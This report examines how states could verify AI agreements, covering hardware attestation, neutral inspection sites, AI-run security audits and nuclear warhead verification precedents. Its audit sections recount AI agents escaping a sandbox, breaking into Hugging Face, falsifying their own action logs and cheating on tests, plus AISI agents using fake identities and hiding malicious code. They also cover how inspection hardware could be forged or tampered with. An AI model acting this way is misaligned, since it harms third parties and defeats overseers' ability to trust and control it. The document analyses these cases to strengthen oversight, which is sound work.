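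Harack distinguishes cases by how sensitive the data is, but it also matters who the other party is. A leading commercial model may be safe enough with a domestic regulator, but it is a valuable target for a rival government. Harack also writes that organisations could apply the OpenMined approach at scale today. That seems too confident even for commercial use, since Trask and colleagues list large groups of chips among the problems still to solve. The timing of messages between the chips might reveal information about the model.

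Physical attacks are the hardest to rule out. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with access to the hardware might steal data from it or add code that changes what it does. They cite a 2025 finding by Lagerros that an attacker can use detailed power readings, taken 1,000 times a second, to extract data from a chip running an AI model, even with confidential computing switched on. Inspectors may want power readings themselves, and Harack and colleagues think aggregated readings don't carry the same danger.

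As of 2023, Nvidia did not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to a company paper cited by Harack and colleagues. Two governments could therefore hardly treat the feature as a guarantee.

The danger depends on where the chip is. If it is in the inspected state's building, the inspecting state can't easily reach it, so the model weights are fairly safe from physical attack. But the inspected state can reach it, and might read the inspecting state's hidden questions. If it extracted the private key from the chip, it could also sign a false statement that the agreed code was running and send the inspecting state a forged clean verdict.

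The inspecting state may be able to tolerate some risk of forgery. In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose that a forger always gets a clean verdict. If the state's initial estimate of the danger is 0.3, a clean verdict still prevents the attack as long as the state thinks fewer than about half of dangerous projects would come with a forged signature. If the initial estimate is 0.6, the limit falls to about 6%. Imperfect hardware could therefore reassure a moderately worried government, but a very suspicious one would need to trust the hardware almost completely.

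Harack and colleagues suggest ways to make tampering harder. Inspectors would examine the machines during installation, and cameras and other sensors would then monitor them for interference. The chips could also respond to a coded message every few seconds, so that removing one to tamper with it would interrupt its responses. But AI chips often break down, so a missing response alone doesn't prove tampering. And if someone has already copied a chip's key, another machine could respond in its place.

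### A data centre on neutral ground

The Oxford report instead proposes checking a developer's work in a different place from where it is done. Equipment at the developer's site would record cryptographic commitments to the data, code and models in use. It could use confidential computing, network devices like Cankaya's taps, or both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

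The checks happen later, in a second data centre, ideally in a country close to neither side. Both governments inspect its hardware and watch over it, and normally nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The developer sends its encrypted data there. The machines compare the data with the earlier commitments, run the inspecting state's secret tests, give both governments the result and then delete the data.

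Encryption could also prevent the developer from using a new model before the check. Hardware at its site would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each state, so neither state could open it alone. The inspecting state would hand over its key once the model had passed. A developer that had spent heavily on training would have a strong reason to clear up doubts quickly. But the inspecting state could also withhold its key to delay a competitor, and the inspected state would surely foresee this.

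Cankaya's audit room would be inside the inspected state's own data centre, so the model would never leave the country. Moving the checks to neutral ground would make a forged verdict less likely but increase the fear of theft, because the most valuable files would travel abroad. The host country could also seize the building. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every storage device there. This would protect the secrets but would also let a cheating state destroy the evidence.

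If software gives an unclear answer, human assessors could go in. They would see only the material the inspected state had agreed to show them, and would send out a single bit for each judgement, possibly by using a flag visible from outside the building. To keep them from passing on what they saw, the two states might at the extreme make them live and work in isolation for years, but Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases.

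The scheme is hard to apply to AI systems that use outside tools. An agent that browses the internet exchanges information with machines that nobody has inspected, and Harack and colleagues concede that this may create unsolvable problems. This limitation is serious because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents were this kind of activity.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, or "a few years" as they put it elsewhere in the report. They think monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and deploy. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.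 New features inside the chips would take years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and operators would have to replace their hardware.

The five years begin when governments commit, so a programme started at the end of 2026 would finish around the end of 2031. Harack and colleagues believe that construction of a neutral data centre could begin almost immediately. The main technical obstacle, which RAND also identified, is that nobody has publicly shown how to defend such a building against the most capable states. Two of those states would have helped to design this one.

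## AI security audits and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. A good security audit should find the kind of weakness the agents exploited before anyone exploits it, so the incident is a useful test case for AI inspectors. It also shows that the AI systems best able to do such audits can be dangerous themselves.

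### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a confined environment without direct internet access, but all could fetch software from a shared internal service. They used this service to leave each other messages, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

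The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

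OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, after gaining administrator access in June | Took the service offline, blocked the flaw and rebuilt it |
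| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again, through a different flaw | Had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI connected the agents to the breach 55 days after they first accessed the internet without authorisation.

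An AI inspector that read the code and network settings might have found the flaws in the shared service, since OpenAI's own models did. But if it had visited on 7 July to check the repair, it would have had good reason to pass the site, because the repair was real. The agents got out through a different flaw the next day, so the inspector would have had to find that flaw too to give a correct verdict.

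Some of the failures were in how staff responded. They saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue, and the people responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the importance of the agents' messages. An inspector could learn this only from records of past alerts and what staff did about them. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An auditor would learn more about that rule by setting off a false alert and timing the response than by reading it.

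### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation is the closest thing so far to an inspection of a leading developer after a security failure. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, about which models took part, what the agents did and why. The investigation was not a security audit, because its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans for repair.

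Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had the reviewers look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later. That left out most of the missed warnings, as well as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

The reviewers could read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

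On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They pointed out the gaps, and the company supplied a much larger set. To check whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages, though the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI. AI inspectors could run the same check at a data centre. An inspected state that wanted to hide part of one record would also have to alter the other to match.

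Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in that time without the model, but calls the AI analysts "often-unreliable". One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

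The AI analysts could also be too lenient. One attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it a harmless description. The AI that summarised this episode didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the reviewers had another AI look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR saw no sign that it had deliberately misled the reviewers but could not rule this out, so an inspector should probably not be a copy of a model it is investigating.

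The logs were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but they show that an AI inspector might read false logs even when the inspected state is honest. A cryptographic commitment wouldn't help if the agent falsified the record first.

### What AI can find

AISI, the British institute, has tried something much closer to an AI security audit on its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's files.

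They found several serious faults nobody had known about. One model devised a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in computing, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

The models reported the most faults when they only read the source code, but an experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. Sorting through them took so long that this method, which looked easiest, required the most human time. The results were clearer when the models could try attacks on the running system. Two states should therefore define a bad verdict by what the inspector managed to do, such as copying a dummy file that stood in for the model weights, rather than by how many faults it reported.

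A working copy would also suit inspection by a rival state, because the inspectors could attack it without gaining access to real secrets. But the inspecting state would need evidence that the copy matched the original, because the inspected state could easily prepare a more secure copy.

AISI also uses simulated company networks, called *cyber ranges*, to compare models. One requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

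With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would finish at least this far ahead about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before, so the improvement is probably real.

The ranges had no active defenders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results are a poor guide to whether a model could steal from a well-defended laboratory undetected. This limitation matters less for an inspector, which has permission to be there and doesn't need to hide. However, an inspector that ignores alarms should also check whether anyone responds to them. During AISI's test of its own platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it.

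The largest set of real results comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People had checked 1,752 of those and found that about 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious.

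Repairs have been much slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to the company's dashboard, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures again when the project was nearly five months old and had 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger listed only 202, along with 245 withdrawn findings. Of the flaws that both had rated, Anthropic's AI rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he accepts that the AI tools are very useful for finding them. He objects that Anthropic's published numbers don't match.

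Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports another objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This weakens Anthropic's claim that its model is exceptional, but it is good for inspections because states would not have to depend on one company for a capable inspector.

### Finding flaws and showing that none remain

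An inspector that breaks into a site proves that the site has a weakness, but a failed attempt does not prove that the site is secure, because the inspector may have been unable to find a weakness that exists. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The older model's list was therefore far from complete.

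A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a clean result may prove. Suppose the inspecting state is 90% sure that a laboratory has a weakness that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, and its inspector finds such weaknesses 80% of the time. If the inspector finds nothing, the chance that a weakness exists is still

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 64%.

Repeating the audit with the same model may not lower this much.

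Comparing the flaws found by two different inspectors gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one inspector finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain. But this assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If there are 20 more flaws that neither inspector could find, the estimate is still 50.

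The two states could also plant flaws and count how many the inspector finds. The inspected state would be tempted to plant easy ones, which would make a weak inspector look good, so the inspecting state or a third party should design them.

An inspector based on an openly published model would also probably miss weaknesses that a well-equipped thief could find. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested on hacking, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading private models. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an attacker with the best private model could manage tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the inspector could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done better than the trend, so the gap may be larger.

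Clean audit results also go out of date. OpenAI's report warns that a site can become insecure through several small changes that seem unrelated to security. The company plans to have AI agents attack its own systems continuously to check that the main defences still work. This suggests that audit verdicts under a treaty should expire, perhaps after a few weeks.

### An inspector that exceeds its instructions

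An AI inspector has to be good at hacking to do a security audit well, and its owner would probably want to switch off the filters that restrict this ability. AISI tested models under those conditions in July 2026, with open access to the internet. Its *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
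|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos used fake identities to promote malicious code, which a human maintainer rejected. When people questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no evidence of damage, but it couldn't tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional.

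Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 21% of its runs, but this shouldn't be taken as a general failure rate. A single agent took most of these actions in one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agents wrongly believed they couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed.

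AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked and is now building one.

Both incidents suggest a problem for security audits. The OpenAI agents mostly misbehaved on tasks that no model had ever solved. Breaking into a really secure laboratory would be such a task, because there would be no way in. Better defences might therefore make an AI inspector more likely to try unapproved methods, such as deceiving staff or attacking a supplier. The inspector's designers would have to make "no way in found" an acceptable answer in training as well as in the treaty. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* adds that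 every leading model AISI tested for cheating cheated, so an inspector might also claim to have carried out checks that it had skipped.

In a rival's data centre, this could start a crisis. If the inspector attacked something outside the agreed area, the inspected state would have to decide whether the inspector had malfunctioned or followed secret orders. Limiting the inspector to a copy of the site without internet access would reduce the danger. The inspected state should also wipe the copy after each visit. Rowstron's inspector forgets everything between questions, but it could still leave notes on the site for the next inspector, as AISI's agents did on the internet.

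### What a bad verdict gives away

Accurate results from a security audit can help an attacker even if they include nothing about how to get in. Suppose a state has ten AI laboratories, three of them poorly defended, and its rival can make only one serious attempt to steal model weights. The attempt has a 60% chance of success at a weak laboratory and a 10% chance at a strong one. If the rival picks a laboratory at random, its chance of success is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. If it learns from an accurate audit which three are weak, it can target one of them and raise its chance to 60%.

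The rival could then look for the way in on its own, and AISI's experience suggests this might be cheap. But the £150 attack started from a researcher's account, so the rival would also need a bribed employee or a stolen password.

One answer is to give the findings only to the inspected state, with a deadline for repairs. The software industry already does something similar, usually publishing flaws 90 days after someone finds them. Anthropic says maintainers take about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and companies using its tools on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Ninety days therefore seems long enough to fix most software flaws, though replacing hardware could take longer.

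Under this rule, the inspecting state learns the result of a second inspection after the deadline. It doesn't learn how bad security was before, or whether criminals stole the weights in the meantime. The second inspection must also be full. OpenAI fixed the first flaw in its shared service within two days, and a check of that flaw alone would have found nothing wrong.

Another rule is to report only passes. This fails if the inspecting state knows which laboratories were inspected, because any of those without a pass must be weak. The inspector could visit half of the laboratories, chosen at random, and keep the list secret. On average, 3.5 of the seven strong laboratories would pass, which leaves 6.5 laboratories without a pass, including the three weak ones. The chance that any one of these is weak is 46%, compared with 30% before, and the rival's chance of a successful theft rises from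 25% to about 33%. But the inspecting state gets no reassurance about half of the strong laboratories. Visiting more laboratories would give it more reassurance but would also make the weak ones easier to identify.

The third option is to publish the results later or publish only the total. If auditors report only that three of ten laboratories failed, the rival's chance of success stays at 25%. The total contains at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information, while ten separate pass-or-fail results contain up to 10. With Glasswing, Anthropic publishes totals first and details after users have had time to update their software.

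Pooling results hides which laboratory is weak, which may be what the inspecting state most needs to know. If that state fears that terrorists will steal one particular model, it learns very little about that model's security from a total of three failures. Totals can also reveal a weak site when the group changes. If three of ten laboratories fail, and the next report leaves out one laboratory and counts two failures, the missing one was probably weak. If all ten fail, the total reveals that every site is weak. A delayed report can describe the defences accurately as they were at inspection, but they may have changed by the time the inspecting state receives it.

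| Rule | What the inspecting state learns | What it doesn't learn | How a weak site might still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair first | Whether each site passes after the deadline | Earlier weaknesses, and thefts before the repair | A site fails the second inspection |
| Passes only | Which sites passed | Whether the others failed or had no inspection | A site goes without a pass for a long time |
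| Pooled results | How many sites failed | Which ones | The group changes, or all its members fail |
| Delayed results | How each site did in the past | How secure it is now | The site still hasn't made the repair |

A combination would probably work best. The inspector would give its findings to the inspected state at once and return after 90 days. The inspecting state would then learn only how many sites still had a serious weakness. If the repairs went well, the total would be zero, which would reassure the inspecting state about every site without helping a thief. A higher total would put pressure on the inspected state without revealing where to attack.

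A security audit would also give the inspected state a free list of faults to fix. A compliance check offers no such benefit, so states might accept security audits more readily. But a rival that supplied the inspector might have trained it to report minor faults and leave out the best way to break in, so the inspected state would be wise to run its own inspector first.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

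A person who works at a laboratory all year can notice things that an inspector would miss between visits. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. How much these *embedded evaluators* could contribute depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator at OpenAI might have questioned the decision of 27 June to let the test continue if they had access to the security alerts, but might never have heard of it if they were restricted to questions and dates that the company had chosen.

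METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted a neutral body with the kind of access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have, and laws to make companies accept its investigations if they don't volunteer.

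Time is another constraint. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to find out which part of a model's training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months, compared with the six days at OpenAI.

A rival government would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by the company. Outside evaluators could still help an AI inspector if both governments had a say in choosing them, for example by confirming that the copy the inspector attacked matched the real system. The evaluators would also need their own computing power. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which the company could have withdrawn at any time.

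## Checking nuclear warheads without seeing their design

Arms-control researchers have worked since about 1990 on a problem much like the AI inspector's. A state that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the objects it takes apart are real warheads. Inspectors could check by measuring the objects' radiation, but the measurements can reveal a warhead's design. The owner wants to hide the design from its rivals, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the owner from sharing such knowledge with states that have no nuclear weapons, even friendly ones.

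The usual way to check a warhead without revealing its design is to use an *information barrier*, a sealed system that takes the secret measurement, compares it with an agreed rule and shows only whether the warhead passed, often with a red or green light. Several countries have built and tested such systems, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

### Two ways to recognise a warhead

Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that counts the rays at each energy records a *spectrum*, which shows what isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons) an object contains. Counting the neutrons that plutonium emits helps to estimate its mass.

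The *attribute method* checks an object for a few agreed properties. *Testing the AVNG* describes a Russian device that checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. Weapons plutonium is generally at least 93% plutonium-239. Even if the other 7% were all plutonium-240, the ratio would be about 0.075, and the object would pass the ratio check. A pass reveals little, because the real mass and ratio could be well inside the limits. However, a state could pass by presenting a plain lump of suitable plutonium and keep the warhead.

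The *template method* compares the object's spectrum with one recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A lump of plutonium would probably fail this test. But if the first warhead was a fake, identical fakes will match it, which specialists call the *initialization problem*. Inspectors could record the template when a crew removes a warhead from a missile in service, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. They could also test the first warhead's attributes.

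### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built one of the first information barriers, CIVET, in the early 1990s. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe a gamma-ray detector connected to a single custom-made circuit board. The board has no operating system, and its only memory is on four removable cards:

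- The program card holds the agreed software.
- The security card, which the inspecting state supplies, holds a short check code for every 16-bit word of that software.
- The template card holds the secret spectra in scrambled form, and the inspected state controls it.
- The working card holds the new measurement and loses it when the power goes off.

The board checks each word of the program against the security card before running it, and stops at the first mismatch. The check codes have at most 8 bits, so different words can share a code, and a random change to one word would escape notice about once in 256 times. Random changes to three words would escape notice about once in 17 million times. A cheat who knew how the codes worked could choose changes more likely to escape notice. As a further check, each state would compile the program itself, and the two would compare the results byte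 by byte.

A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics then studied the design from the viewpoints of a guard and a cheat. The team liked the simple hardware, detailed documentation and lack of an operating system. It had reservations about the software's reliance on commercial products, including Microsoft compilers, because nobody had described their inner workings to the team.

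A cheat could use many tricks, such as disguising a memory chip as an ordinary capacitor or faking a reading by shining a radioactive source through the wall. The software might contain a hidden function that gave a false result whenever the detector picked up a certain radioactive label on the container. Simple remedies include measuring the voltage with the power off, which can reveal a hidden battery, and testing known samples just above and below the limit, which shows whether the device measures correctly. But known samples wouldn't expose the label trick, because the cheat would leave the label off them.

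Sandia National Laboratories developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It grew out of a device that workers at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, had used since 1994 to identify the plutonium cores, or *pits*, inside closed containers. CIVET used one processor for everything, but TRIS used two. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes them as identical small computers with a steel plate about a centimetre thick between them. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, while the "black" one runs the screen and keypad.

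The two computers exchange flashes of light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data is inside, they can send only whole-number codes, and for each code the black computer displays a message its designers wrote in advance. Even if the red computer malfunctions, it cannot directly put a spectrum on the screen.

To test an object, TRIS sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy groups. For each group *i*, it takes the difference between the measurement *m*ᵢ and the template *t*ᵢ, divides it by the expected uncertainty *σ*ᵢ, and squares the result. The score is roughly the average over all the groups:

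χ² ≈ (1/17) Σ ((*m*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)².

A genuine warhead should score about 1, and TRIS accepts anything below 4. If the uncertainties are estimated correctly, chance alone would push fewer than one genuine warhead in a million over this limit, but setting the limit so high also makes it easier for a good fake to pass. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) remarks that TRIS uses surprisingly little data to identify a warhead, though the paper counts 16 groups.

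Under the earlier INF and START treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. The Sandia designers of the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) wanted the inspected state to supply it, because they thought protecting the secret data mattered more than convincing the inspectors. The inspectors would then have to check that their rival's machine had not been rigged to give false results.

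Inspectors could check the device's steel case with a ten-minute scan that reveals any holes and reads the pattern of metal crystals in the welds, which is unique to each case. They could also type in a number of their choice, which the device combines with its software to compute a hash. This hash has to match the one from an identical device whose software they already trust. The inspected state can't prepare the hash in advance because it doesn't know which number the inspectors will choose. Both sides also contribute random numbers to the key that signs the template, so neither can work out the key and forge a template alone.

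A tampered device might still pass the software check if it computed hashes from a clean copy of the software while running a different program. The check therefore relies on the inspectors knowing about all the memory in the box. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports two weaknesses in the first TRIS: one programmable chip held data that the software check didn't cover, and the unit that processed the detector's signals sat outside the protected case. Sandia completed the second version in 2011, according to *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024), which describes a third. Sandia was still improving a fairly simple device more than 20 years after the original.

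### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to plan how the agency could check plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Waiting until the two states had converted the material into forms that revealed no secrets could have delayed the checks for years. The 34 tonnes of plutonium that each state had agreed to dispose of would take about 20 years to process, according to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) by Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the project.

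The partners considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. They therefore chose the attribute method with an information barrier. The state that owned the material would have the equipment built at home and certify that it leaked nothing. The IAEA would then have to *authenticate* the equipment, or confirm that it worked as agreed and that nobody had tampered with it. The agency's normal procedures didn't fit these restrictions, and Shea called authentication its most challenging task.

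*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how American laboratories showed a Russian delegation an information barrier. The Russians chose which sample the Americans would measure a second time, and they saw a watchdog circuit shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

Russia's counterpart was the AVNG, the device with the three questions. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for it and the Russian institute VNIIEF built it at Sarov. It had two modes. In the open mode, it displayed all the data from an unclassified sample, so visitors could see that it measured properly. In the secure mode, it showed only red and green lights. *AVNG System Demonstration* (2010) reports that VNIIEF demonstrated both modes to American and Russian specialists in June 2009. The open mode is a useful check, but a cheat could build a machine that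 measured properly only in that mode.

By then the initiative had been over for seven years. After elections in both countries, the new administrations decided, as Shea later put it, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Neither state had ever made a legal commitment. The technical work had produced a working machine, although Shea still counted authentication among the unresolved issues.

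### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check a nuclear-armed one. From 2007 they designed an information barrier together, and each country built a copy. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the barrier, which consists of a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered box of standard electronic parts. The box shows a green light if enough of the declared material is present and a red light if not, then deletes the data.

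Britain and Norway tried the barrier in June 2009 at a mock weapons plant in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid risking the spread of secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". Odin contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and the software looked for cobalt. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. This showed that a barrier could fit into an inspection, but it gave little evidence about whether the barrier could recognise a warhead. The teams also only pretended to authenticate the equipment.

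Many of the problems were in the procedures around the device. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Torland covered its secret tools with sheets, which could also have hidden stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what they called obvious weaknesses.

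That confidence may come partly from the teams' good relations, which grew friendlier as the work went on. An American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 went less smoothly, and FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* says it showed that such confidence "could be easily disrupted". A feeling of confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate, and rival states would start with less goodwill.

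In December 2010, Norway and Britain returned to their real roles, with Norway inspecting and Britain hosting at its Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building's plans and described it ambiguously. The Norwegian inspectors left without knowing enough about the room or the container to judge whether someone could fake a reading, so they couldn't plan how to use the barrier.

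In 2012 the team tested the barrier at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams, and then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. By 2015 the barrier could confirm in a laboratory that the proportion of plutonium-239 was above an agreed limit. The team had also written the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check. The two governments still described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

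None of the measures in the 2009 exercise could confirm that the bomb was an Odin. The inspectors had to accept documents from Torland as supporting evidence, and Norway and Britain left the initialization problem unsolved.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

The inspected state needs to know that the device leaks nothing, and the inspecting state needs to know that the verdict is genuine. Either could examine the device thoroughly in private, but the last to have it could also alter it. The inspectors might add a transmitter, or their hosts might add a switch that produces a passing result. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* identifies the main problem as the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that inspectors can authenticate.

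Designing the device jointly lets both sides know what it should look like inside, but doesn't prove that a particular copy follows the plans. To check this, the inspected state could make several copies and let the inspectors pick one to use and others to take apart. The inspectors can't freely examine the copy they used, because its memory may hold traces of secret data. In the UK–Norway design, they could check every module after use except the one that processed the data.

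Suppose the inspected state makes ten copies and alters some of them. The cheating succeeds if the inspectors choose an altered copy for use and take apart only unaltered ones. If the inspectors can recognise any alteration, the chances of success are as follows.

| Copies altered | Inspectors take apart one | Inspectors take apart five | Inspectors take apart nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
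| 2 | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking more copies apart stops the cheat from altering several, but a single altered copy always has a one-in-ten chance of being the one in use. Reducing that to 1% takes a hundred copies, which could be affordable. Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification* describes a simple barrier called the IBX with parts costing about $700, so a hundred sets would cost about $70,000. Doing this with a data centre's equipment would be much harder.

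The selection protects only against changes made beforehand, so someone has to watch or seal the chosen copy until it is measured. This is why Sandia put so much effort into its welds.

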